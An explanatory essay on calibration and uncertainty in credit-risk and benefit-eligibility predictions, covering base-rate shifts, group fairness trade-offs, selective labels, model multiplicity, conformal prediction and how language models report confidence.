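### Measurements on loan data

The newest credit models still need this check. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3 was the best at ranking borrowers, with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method. TabPFN-3 is trained in advance on artificial tables and reads a lender's past cases as examples instead of being fitted to them. But it predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. CatBoost predicted 1.27 points too many on average, and plain logistic regression was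 off by only 0.08. These figures compare the average prediction with the overall default rate, so they cannot show errors that cancel out between safe and risky borrowers. TabPFN-3's bias matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a lender that used its predictions to set money aside for expected losses would set aside too little.

Tiwari (2026) built *CredWise*, a prototype for supporting loan officers, using 1.3 million loans from the US online lender LendingClub. The model learned from loans issued up to 2016 and was tested on 56,311 from 2018. Because only about a fifth of the loans had defaulted, Tiwari gave defaults extra weight in training, a common technique that pushes predicted default probabilities up. The raw probabilities were off by 28.6 points on average (the ECE). Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 5.9 points and the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.127. It lowered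 one applicant's predicted probability of default from 90 to 61 percent, though the application had not changed.

Tiwari also reports a simple benchmark that makes the improvement look smaller. Predicting the 2018 default rate of 15.75 percent for every borrower scores 0.133, and the recalibrated model beats that by 4 percent. The benchmark has a slight advantage, because nobody knew the 2018 rate in advance. Using the 2017 rate of 23.1 percent would have scored 0.138. The fall in the default rate between those two years probably also explains much of the 5.9 points that remained, since Tiwari fitted the correction without 2018 outcomes.

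### When the economy changes

Calibration is specific to a time period as well as to a population. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) tracks US home loans using records from the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Of the loans made in 2004, 1.3 percent defaulted within 24 months, compared with 9.8 percent of those made in 2007 and 0.4 percent of those made in 2010. A model perfectly calibrated for 2004 loans would have greatly underestimated defaults on 2007 loans, and a bank would have had to wait up to two years for the outcomes that showed the error.

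Such changes often harm a model's ranking less than its percentages. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 from 2016. They fixed their criteria before looking at the results. The AUC did not fall, and was between 0.61 and 0.66 across the models. But the default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent, and the ECE was between 7 and 8 points. Shifting all predictions by one constant, the *b* of Platt scaling, reduced the ECE to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Because Shoeibi and colleagues took that constant from the 2016 outcomes, the shift helps diagnose the error but is not a usable repair.

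A lender that expects a new default rate can make a similar correction in advance. It multiplies each applicant's odds of default by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. With the LendingClub rates, this factor is (0.233/0.767) / (0.156/0.844), or about 1.64. An applicant with an 80 percent chance of repayment has default odds of 0.25. The correction raises those odds to 0.41, which lowers the chance of repayment to 71 percent.

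This formula is right only if defaulters and repayers each look the same as before and the only change is that there are more defaulters. If the default rate rose because riskier people applied, and each kind of applicant still repays as often as before, the old percentages are still correct and the formula would make them less accurate. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows in an example how much the corrected probabilities depend on which of these assumptions the analyst makes.

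Both changes can happen at once, and in opposite directions. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) compares US loans from 2006 and 2010. The default rate among borrowers with low credit scores fell from 6.36 to 2.77 percent because lenders had tightened their rules after the financial crisis and accepted only the stronger applicants in that group. But a person with the same characteristics was more likely to default in 2010 than in 2006.

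A change in which loans are recorded can look like a change in the economy. Shoeibi and colleagues used data that contain only loans that had already been repaid or written off, and that do not show when the record closed. They therefore could not tell whether borrowers had become riskier or the later loans were a different selection. Similarly, HMRC's early figures on child benefit were misleading because the cases that closed first were not typical of the rest.

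### Accurate for whom?

A system can be calibrated overall but wrong about large groups of people. Suppose it gives 100 employees and 100 self-employed applicants each an 80 percent chance of repaying. If 90 of the employees and 70 of the self-employed repay, the overall repayment rate is 80 percent, as predicted, but the prediction is wrong for both groups. Calibration within groups requires the stated figures to match outcomes in each group. Sargeant and colleagues warn that without it, a rule that sends uncertain cases to manual review can send some groups to review more often because of an error in the model.

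Checking employees and the self-employed separately can still miss errors among young self-employed renters. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of a long list of groups, which may overlap. A typical procedure searches for a group, and a level of prediction within it, where predictions and outcomes differ by more than a set tolerance. It shifts those predictions to match the outcomes, then searches again. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the squared gap times the share of people affected, so the process must end. For example, correcting a 5-point gap for a tenth of all applicants lowers the score by 0.00025. The amount of data again limits the method, because in a group of 60 people, chance alone can move the observed rate 10 points in either direction from a true rate of 80 percent.

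Even when a system is perfectly calibrated within each group, its errors can still affect some groups more than others. In the following example, a bank uses the same system, with a threshold of 90 percent, for two groups of 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted 95% | 800 people, 760 would repay | 400 people, 380 would repay |
| Predicted 50% | 200 people, 100 would repay | 600 people, 300 would repay |
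| Base rate of repayment | 86% | 68% |
| Would repay but refused | 100 of 860 (12%) | 300 of 680 (44%) |
| Would default but approved | 40 of 140 (29%) | 20 of 320 (6%) |

Every percentage is accurate in both groups, but a person in group B who would repay is almost four times as likely to be turned away as one in group A.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable. The theorem concerns average scores. It asks for calibration within each group, for repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and for defaulters to have the same average score in both groups. Let *b* be a group's base rate of repayment, *y* the average score of its repayers and *x* that of its defaulters. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate:

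*b* = *by* + (1 − *b*)*x*, which rearranges to *b*(1 − *y* + *x*) = *x*.

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the system would have to predict every outcome perfectly. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal.

If a check flags wrong claims with the same error rates in two groups, its flags will be correct less often in the group where wrong claims are rarer.

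An organisation can use accurate scores and still make decisions with equal error rates. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls it a misconception that the theorem rules this out, because the theorem applies both requirements to the scores, and an organisation can keep its scores calibrated while setting its decision rule separately. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) applies this approach to COMPAS, a US tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and removes the imbalance in error rates while the scores stay calibrated.

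To refuse only 12 percent of the repayers in group B, the bank would have to approve nearly three quarters of that group's applicants with a figure of 50 percent, while refusing everyone in group A with the same figure. It would also approve 75 percent of group B's defaulters instead of 6 percent. No calibration test can show whether that is fair, so the accountable owner has to choose which inequality to accept, within the law.

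### Refused applicants have no outcome

All of these tests need outcomes, but a lender has outcomes only for the people it approved, a problem known as selective labels. LendingClub's 2012 files contain 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026), so repayment is unknown for 86 percent of applications. The files also record amounts differently for the two groups. For rejections they show the amount the applicant requested, but for loans they may show a reduced amount that LendingClub agreed to.

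The missing outcomes are those of the people who were refused. If the bank in the first example had always applied a 90 percent threshold, it would have outcomes only for the top row of its table. That row is off by 1 point, so the bank would conclude that its system was well calibrated and miss the 10-point error among the people it turned away.

A lender can approve some applicants at random to learn how those it would normally reject repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of 39,579 customers accepted in the normal way, 39 percent fell at least three months behind with payments, compared with 66 percent of 1,967 applicants approved at random. Monedo normally accepted between 20 and 40 percent of applicants, so if the two samples are comparable, roughly 73 to 84 percent of those it rejected would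 have fallen that far behind. The scorecard therefore helped Monedo avoid bad loans, but about a fifth of the people it turned away would probably have repaid.

The random sample also showed that testing only on accepted customers can be very misleading. Such a test misjudged the scorecard's AUC by about 0.12, a large error on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a simulation by the same researchers, it put the share of newly approved loans that would go bad at 1.4 percent, when the true figure was 21 percent.

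Lenders without random approvals often use reject inference, which estimates whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest version counts them all as defaulters. On Monedo's data, this gave an AUC of 0.668, compared with 0.798 when rejected applicants were ignored. Kozodoi and colleagues reached 0.817 with their own method, which labels only those rejected applicants who are not too different from accepted ones and whose outcomes a simple model predicts with high confidence. They describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

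Using the rejected applicants to test the scorecard was more useful. The procedure draws a random outcome for each rejected applicant, using the probability from an earlier scorecard, then calculates the AUC for all applicants. It repeats this many times. The average AUC differed from the true value by only 0.01. The procedure still relies on the earlier scorecard being roughly right about people whose repayment nobody saw.

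That assumption is safest where a computer made the earlier decisions from recorded facts alone. In that case, accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts should repay about equally often, although very few of the riskiest may have been accepted. The assumption fails where loan officers used information missing from the file. If they approved only the low-scoring applicants who made a good impression in person, the repayment record of those approved will make the rejected ones look safer than they are.

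Statisticians can correct for such hidden reasons if they find a shadow variable, a fact that helps predict repayment but did not affect approval once repayment and the other recorded facts are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger dataset and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was inevitable because a lender that wants to predict repayment uses every fact that helps. Approving even a small number of applicants at random would solve the problem, but collecting more data of the same kind would not.

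### What benefit agencies can learn

A rejected loan applicant never has the chance to repay, but an agency can still find out whether a refused household was eligible. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that can occur only after approval, such as repayment, from outcomes that exist but are hidden, such as eligibility. Hidden outcomes have long been a problem in medicine, where doctors often confirm a disease only in patients they select for a definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that this selection can bias estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy, which researchers call verification bias.

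An agency that investigates only flagged claims has the same problem. It learns how many of its flags are right, but nothing about the wrong claims that the system cleared. If it then trains a new model only on the investigated cases, the model will have few examples of the kinds of error that the old system never flagged.

Appeals are even more selective. Successful appeals, such as those in HMRC's pilot, give only a minimum count of mistakes, because some wrongly refused families will not have appealed. Appeals also rarely reveal overpayments, because people who receive too much money seldom challenge the decision.

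Random audits, such as those behind the SNAP error rates, avoid this selection, but they contain few of the cases that matter most to a reviewer. To check an 80 percent predicted chance of error to within 5 points, an agency needs about 250 audited cases with that prediction. If the system gives a figure that high to 2 percent of households, a purely random audit would have to cover more than 12,000 households to find enough cases. With a smaller audit, the agency has to group predictions of, say, 50 to 90 percent and can test only whether they are right on average.

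## The uncertainty that a single percentage leaves out

A percentage based on few cases is less reliable as well as hard to test. Suppose a bank's system shows a loan officer the same figure for two applicants, an 80 percent chance of repaying. The first resembles 4,000 past borrowers, of whom 3,200 repaid. The second, a beekeeper with income from two countries, resembles only 10, of whom 8 repaid. Using Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the repayment rate is 79 to 81 percent in the first group and 49 to 94 percent in the second.

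If the bank's threshold is 90 percent and it has to decide at once, it should refuse both applicants. The expected loss is the same for both, as long as 80 percent is the bank's best estimate for each. The difference between them matters when the bank can find out more before deciding. A thousand more cases like the first applicant's would leave the estimate at about 80 percent, while a thousand like the beekeeper's could raise it above the threshold or lower it to 50.

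### Chance and missing knowledge

Even a bank that knew a group's repayment rate exactly could not tell which borrowers would lose their jobs or fall ill. Researchers call this uncertainty in the outcome itself aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, such as having only ten comparable cases.

More cases of the same kind reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. A new fact about the applicant can reduce the aleatoric part, as *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, points out. Suppose two thirds of the 4,000 borrowers had permanent job contracts, and 95 percent of them repaid, compared with 50 percent of the others. The average is still 80 percent, but once the first applicant hands in a permanent contract, the estimate becomes 95 percent and the bank approves the loan. This works only if the bank also recorded the contracts of past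 borrowers. In a benefit case, one pay stub can remove most of the doubt.

Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is the same for the beekeeper and the first applicant. Sargeant and colleagues use it in their legal analysis to decide when a system should withhold or flag a prediction. Entropy is 0 for a prediction of 0 or 100 percent and highest, at 1 bit, for a prediction of 50 percent. For 80 percent it is 0.72 bits, no matter how many cases the prediction is based on.

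Lenders face both kinds of uncertainty with people who have thin files, meaning little or no recorded credit history. If a bank has lent to thousands of such people, it may know their average repayment rate precisely but still be unable to predict which of them will repay. If it has rarely lent to them, it does not know the average either. Sargeant and colleagues note that past discrimination can leave some groups with sparser or noisier records, so predictions about their members are more often uncertain.

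### Doubts about the division

The contract example shows that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty can move. A coin toss counts as pure chance until someone measures the coin's position and speed, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is clear only within a given model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise concludes that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

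Methods meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty do not do so cleanly, according to the evidence in *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents. Aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar cases, supposedly an epistemic task, about as well as epistemic estimates did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers as well as aleatoric ones did. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in a different paper whose title also begins with *Position*, show that when a model has a systematic error, such methods overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. For a lender, this is more dangerous than the reverse, because uncertainty that more data could reduce then looks like unavoidable chance.

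Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much of the usual data is collected. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example. All the training cases come from one region, where outcomes are coin flips. In a second region, a hidden fact fixes the outcome. A million more cases from the first region reveal nothing about the second, but a single case from the second is enough to determine its outcome. A bank that has never lent to students is in a similar position. More loans to office workers may tell it very little about students, but a few loans to students would tell it more. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data can reduce and the kind that only data from elsewhere can reduce. A statement that the system "needs more data" is incomplete unless it specifies which data.

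### Equally accurate models that disagree

The beekeeper's figure could also change if the bank trained its model again. Several models can be about equally accurate but give the same person different scores, which is called model multiplicity. These models can differ because developers choose which past loans to include and which type of model and settings to use, and because many training methods use random numbers. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) adds the choice of how to judge the finished model. Better engineering does not remove the problem. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that as long as a model makes errors, another model can make as many errors about different people.

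*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases, which the following table adapts to loans. Each case has two yes-or-no facts, A and B, and each model weights them and adds them up, as logistic regression does.

| Facts that apply | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
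| Only B | 25 repaid | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Only A | 25 repaid | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Both | 25 defaulted | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Every model is correct for 75 of the 100 people, and no model of this type can do better. Marx and colleagues define two measures of the conflict. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the bank replaced its model with one competitor. Here it is 50 percent, because any two models differ on 50 people. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competitor. Here it is 100 percent, because every row contains both answers.

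Accuracy limits the discrepancy because when two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The number of people they disagree on therefore can't exceed their combined number of errors. In the table, each model makes 25 errors, and they disagree on 50 people, the maximum possible.

A third measure comes from retraining. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, draw many random samples from the training data, train a model on each and ask how often two of these models agree about a person. If *B* models split into *B*₁ that approve and *B*₀ that refuse, this self-consistency is

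1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

If 80 of 100 models predict that an applicant will repay a loan and 20 predict default, the probability that two models picked at random agree is about 0.68. A reviewer could easily misread the 80 to 20 split as an 80 percent chance of repayment. The split measures agreement among the models, and even 100 models that all agreed could be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for medical diagnoses.

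Counting how often models reach opposite decisions can exaggerate how much they disagree. With a threshold of 90 percent, two models that predict 89 and 91 percent reach opposite decisions although they nearly agree about the risk. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) finds that reversals cluster near decision thresholds and become rarer with more training data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) avoids the exaggeration by counting only people whose predicted probability moves by at least a chosen amount, such as 10 percentage points.

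### How much models disagree about credit

Models that perform almost equally well are easy to find in lending. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) examined nine public credit datasets and found that, on each, between 45 and 100 percent of the candidate models performed close enough to the best one to count as its equals. These percentages alone do not show how often the models disagree, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that a larger set of good models does not necessarily disagree about more people.

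Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how often models disagree about individual customers. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models of credit card default that differed only in their random starting number, and their accuracy stayed between about 79.3 and 79.8 percent. Two of these models that were each wrong about roughly 20.5 percent of customers could disagree about almost none of them or as many as 41 percent, depending on how much their errors overlap. Models can even agree on every decision for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites two credit models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other based on facts such as income and tax history.

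The best-known counts of conflicting decisions come from criminal justice. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model only 1 percent less accurate than the best that changed the prediction for over 17 percent of people. The choice among all such models affected 44 percent. Outside the courts, two similarly accurate admissions models put over 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

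Such figures depend on how much worse than the best model another model can be and still count as equally good. In their experiment on US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best, which was right 77.6 percent of the time. A bank has good reason not to use a model that makes many more mistakes, so disagreement with such a model is weak evidence that the bank's choice was arbitrary. A figure for ambiguity should always be reported with the tolerance used.

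### Whether an arbitrary choice can justify a refusal

A refused applicant may learn that another model, equally accurate, would have approved the loan. The bank cannot then defend the refusal by saying that its model is better. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) addresses this problem, which Black and co-authors called a "crisis of justifiability". Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with 100 retrained models that all gave the same prediction for one defendant but split about evenly over another. The training process supports neither prediction for the second defendant, so the outcome depends on which model the court happens to use. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that where good models conflict strongly, an organisation should not rely on any of them alone and should involve a person.

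One reply is that models often conflict less than they do in the worst case. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models that predict reoffending by prison inmates agreed much more than theory guarantees. Where the models still disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving the inmate the lowest risk that any of them assigns. A lender could likewise approve everyone whom at least one good model would approve, but it would lose money on those who defaulted. In the table above, it would approve all 100 applicants, and 50 of them would default.

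Letting the models vote takes less effort. If the four models in the table vote, the majority is right about all 100 people, because each model makes its mistakes on a different group. Real models share many of their errors, so the gain is usually smaller, and a vote cannot help where the models split evenly. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain when self-consistency falls below 0.75, which means at least 86 of 100 models have to agree before the system answers. Under this rule, the system would abstain on everyone in the table, since each vote there is three to one, even though the majority is always right.

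They tested both steps on 244,107 mortgage applications in New York from 2017. The data record whether lenders granted each mortgage, so the models learned to predict lenders' decisions, not repayment. Among applications that lenders had approved, a single model wrongly predicted refusal for 10.1 percent of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 9.4 percent of others. When the system abstained on inconsistent cases, the rates among the remaining cases fell to 3.3 and 2.2 percent. Much of that improvement came from excluding difficult applications, and the system abstained often. A second version, which averaged models before checking for agreement, abstained less. Its error rates were 8.0 and 5.8 percent, so the gap between the groups was 2.2 points, compared with 0.7 for the single model.

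Abstention is worthwhile if the person who takes over can get information the models lacked, for example by asking for a missing document, as a caseworker can. A loan officer who sees only the same file may decide just as arbitrarily as the model would have.

Some disagreement between models may also be worth keeping. If all lenders used one model, an applicant it misjudged would be turned away everywhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) discusses this harm alongside arbitrary choice. With several models in the market, the same person might get a loan from another lender. A bank with many equally accurate models can also choose one that does not depend on gender. It can then give a refused applicant a reason for its choice of model, whereas a random starting number gives it no such reason. The objection is still mostly valid where the models' probabilities are far apart and the bank has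 not checked. Where they differ by a point or two around the threshold, the applicant is a borderline case of the kind that any threshold produces.

### Three ways to put a range on a prediction

The first method is retraining on resampled data, which statisticians call the bootstrap. The bank draws 10,000 loans at random from its 10,000 past loans, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It trains a model on this sample and records the new applicant's predicted probability. After 200 rounds, it drops the five lowest and five highest predictions, and the rest form a 95 percent range.

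Estimating the uncertainty in a prediction requires varying the data. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial test in which half the people were impossible to classify. Training ten thousand models on the same data, with different settings and random numbers, missed much of the conflict because the models behaved too much alike. Training just 200 models on resampled data revealed most of it. But resampling cannot produce cases that the bank never had. For the beekeeper, with 8 repayments among 10 similar borrowers, resampling those ten gives a range from 50 to 100 percent. If all ten had repaid, every sample would show 100 percent and the range would have no width, even though ten cases cannot establish that such borrowers always repay.

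Bayesian methods avoid this by starting from a belief about the repayment rate and updating it with the data. Suppose the bank's experience with other borrowers suggests a rate of about 90 percent, and it gives that belief the weight of 20 cases, 18 of them repaid. Adding the beekeeper's ten comparable borrowers makes 26 repayments in 30, or 87 percent, with a 95 percent range from 73 to 96. For the first applicant, the 20 imagined cases have almost no effect beside 4,000 real ones, and the estimate stays at 80. The two applicants now have different figures, but the beekeeper's depends heavily on the starting belief. If the bank had started by treating every repayment rate as equally likely, the beekeeper's figure would be 75 percent.

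For large models, the full Bayesian calculation usually takes too much computation, so developers often train an ensemble of several models with different random starts and use the spread of their predictions. Young shows that this spread can understate or overstate uncertainty. Depending on how developers train the models, it can shrink to zero while uncertainty remains, or mostly reflect a setting that controls the random starts. Jiménez and colleagues add that each current method captures only some sources of variation. A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence that the system has enough information about an applicant.

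Conformal prediction, the third method, puts limits on the outcome rather than on the probability. It leaves the model as it is and uses cases with known outcomes to decide which answers to rule out. Suppose the bank holds back 99 past loans from training and accepts an error rate of 10 percent. For each loan it calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the outcome fits the prediction. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. A borrower with an 80 percent prediction gets 0.2 after repaying and 0.8 after defaulting. The bank sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

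(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90.

If this 90th smallest score is 0.70, then for a new applicant the bank keeps every outcome that would score 0.70 or less. When the predicted chance of repayment is 80 percent, repayment would score 0.2 and default 0.8, so only repayment remains. At 60 percent, the scores would be 0.4 and 0.6, so both outcomes remain and the system has no definite answer.

The method works because, if the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places the score is no larger than the cut-off, so the true outcome stays in the set. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will leave both outcomes open more often.

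For a quantity such as income, the result is a range. If an agency's system estimates a single applicant's monthly income at $1,500 and the 90th smallest error among 99 checked cases was $310, the range is $1,190 to $1,810. That range includes the SNAP limit of $1,729, so the agency should ask for proof.

### What the 90 percent guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over all applicants and over all the sets of 99 loans that the bank might have held back. With one particular set, the method could easily keep the true outcome for 86 or 94 percent of future applicants. The rate can also differ between groups. If the method keeps the true outcome for 93 percent of 900 employees and 63 percent of 100 self-employed people, the overall rate is 90 percent. The bank can set a separate cut-off for each group, but with a 10 percent error target it needs at least nine held-back cases in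 a group before the method can rule out any outcome, and many more for a stable result. No such method can guarantee 90 percent for the beekeeper alone without further assumptions.

A loan officer can easily overestimate how reliable a definite answer is. Suppose the system is permitted 10 errors among 100 applicants and leaves both outcomes open for 40 applicants. It cannot be wrong about those 40, so all 10 errors fall among the other 60. An answer of only "repays" or only "defaults" is then wrong one time in six.

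The rank argument also fails if the new applicants differ from the held-back cases. This happens when the economy changes and whenever a lender has outcomes only for people it approved.

### Wrong facts in the file

All of these methods start from the facts on file, which may be wrong. If earlier files contained similar mistakes, a calibrated prediction or a conformal guarantee includes their average effect, but the range does not widen for the person whose own file is wrong. When a caseworker mistypes an income, 200 retrained models will all use the same wrong figure, and their predictions may agree closely despite the error.

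*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes this problem among digital lenders in Kenya, based on nine months of fieldwork in Nairobi and 32 interviews, mostly with people who build or use credit scores. Kenyan credit bureaus hold little data on many young people and rural women, so start-ups read the text messages on applicants' phones, with permission, to reconstruct their mobile-money payments. A bank's product lead admitted that the reconstruction is not fully accurate.

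A lender entering this market has no repayment records to learn from. A data scientist who had built early scorecards for a large bank called the method "guesswork, but expert guesswork". One start-up, which the researchers call Moonshot, assumed that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would easily repay small loans, but only about 20 percent of its first borrowers repaid. The start-up found that many of those with high cash flow borrowed from five or six lenders at once and did not much mind the small penalties. Retraining on the payment data alone could not have exposed the mistake, because that data did not show how these people treat a small debt.

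Moonshot now gives doubtful applicants a lower credit limit instead of refusing them, and raises it if they repay. These small loans, some worth only a few dollars, give the lender repayment data it would otherwise lack. The data are not entirely representative, because borrowers who know the rule can repay small loans to qualify for a large one.

Practitioners also expect less from scores for new customers. They commonly report the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus 1. A bank data scientist considered a Gini of 0.6 (an AUC of 0.80) good for existing customers but 0.3 (an AUC of 0.65) decent for new ones, because data on them are scarce. Another banker was frustrated that scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 were followed by default rates of 15 to 30 percent. A Gini that high does not imply a particular default rate, although Mwesigwa and colleagues suggest it should mean defaults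 of 3 to 6 percent. Like the AUC, the Gini reflects only how well the score ranks applicants, while the default rate also depends on who applies and where the lender sets its threshold.

The clearest input error involves phone numbers. Many lenders identify borrowers by phone number, and phone companies reassign numbers that have been inactive for a while. An engineering manager at a phone company described a number that had belonged to six or seven people, most of whom had used digital loans. The new holder can inherit a stranger's unpaid loan and even a listing as a defaulter. The score may be well calibrated, and every retrained model may give the same score, because they all use the stranger's record. To find the error, someone has to ask the applicant how long they have had the number.

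## When a language model says how sure it is

A caseworker can ask a language model whether a household must report a cut in working hours, and then ask how sure it is. The model might reply, "I am 80 percent confident." That figure looks like a credit model's 80 percent but is produced differently. The credit model's developers fitted its weights to records of who repaid. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and its developers then train it further on answers graded by people or other programs. It produces the "80" the same way it produces the rest of the reply. Unless its developers also trained it to match its stated confidence to how often it is right, the figure is not based on any count of right and wrong answers.

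A model's stated confidence can still be informative. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, answers with higher stated confidence were more often right. But answers given with 80 percent confidence may not be right 80 times in 100. That depends partly on how the confidence figure was obtained.

### Four ways to get a figure

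The simplest way to get a confidence level from a language model is to ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer each multiple-choice question and give a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer was correct. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text. But the figures are often coarse. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini how likely patients were to return to hospital, and it often gave 35 or 65 percent for quite different patients. They also cite evidence that models can contradict themselves when asked whether an event will happen and then whether it will not. For example, a model might put the chance of repayment at 70 percent and the chance of default at 45 percent.

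A second source of confidence figures is the set of scores the model computes as it writes. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) applied this to invented mortgage applications. They allowed only two answers, A for approval and B for refusal, and measured confidence as the difference between the two logits. The formula from logistic regression converts this difference into the probability that the model writes "A", not the probability that the applicant will repay. Confidence was the same for applicants with typically Black and typically White names. Yet they could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds by strengthening the model's internal signal for race, so equal confidence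 figures did not rule out a hidden bias.

Token probabilities are hard to use for long answers. If a model writes 50 tokens with a probability of 98 percent each, the probability of that exact text is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, even though many other wordings would have meant the same thing. Perplexity adjusts for length by taking 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 1.02 here. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) uses perplexity and entropy to rank language models' decisions on small-business loans from confident to doubtful. But low perplexity means only that the wording was predictable, so a common mistake can also have low perplexity.

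Many commercial services do not disclose token probabilities, and training a model to follow instructions can distort them. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident when researchers used the probabilities of their answer letters. Asking the models to state a probability in their written answer gave better calibration but slightly weaker predictions. Smaller open models still have the problem. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), confidence from a single likelihood had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 29 points, and a method that contrasts likelihoods reduced it to 14.

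Sampling measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Answers can vary because most models choose tokens partly at random. If the agency asks ten times whether the household must report the change and eight answers are yes, agreement is 80 percent. As with retrained credit models, all ten answers can be wrong in the same way. Nan and colleagues asked two models for the default risk of 300 LendingClub loans. Averaging ten answers instead of taking one raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUC, which measures how well it ranks borrowers, from 0.61 to 0.64, and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at about 0.53. With 300 loans, changes that small could easily be due to chance.

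Rewording the question is a harder test than repeating it. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that some models' loan decisions varied with little connection to the applicant, while two of Google's Gemma models responded mainly to the applicant's profile. Even a stable answer can depend on something irrelevant. According to *Accept or Deny?* (2025), the application's ID number influenced most of language models' decisions on a US loan dataset. Asking the same question ten times would not reveal this, because the ID number would be the same each time.

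The fourth option is a separate checker, a second model that takes the question and the answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. If it learns from answers that experts have marked, it produces its figure in much the same way as a credit model. The simplest version takes only the first model's stated confidence and recalibrates it. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5-mini's stated confidence from 22 to 7 points on a test about US monetary policy. The Brier score improved only from 0.276 to 0.232, compared with 0.25 for giving every answer 50 percent. The corrected figures were closer to the model's actual accuracy on average but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

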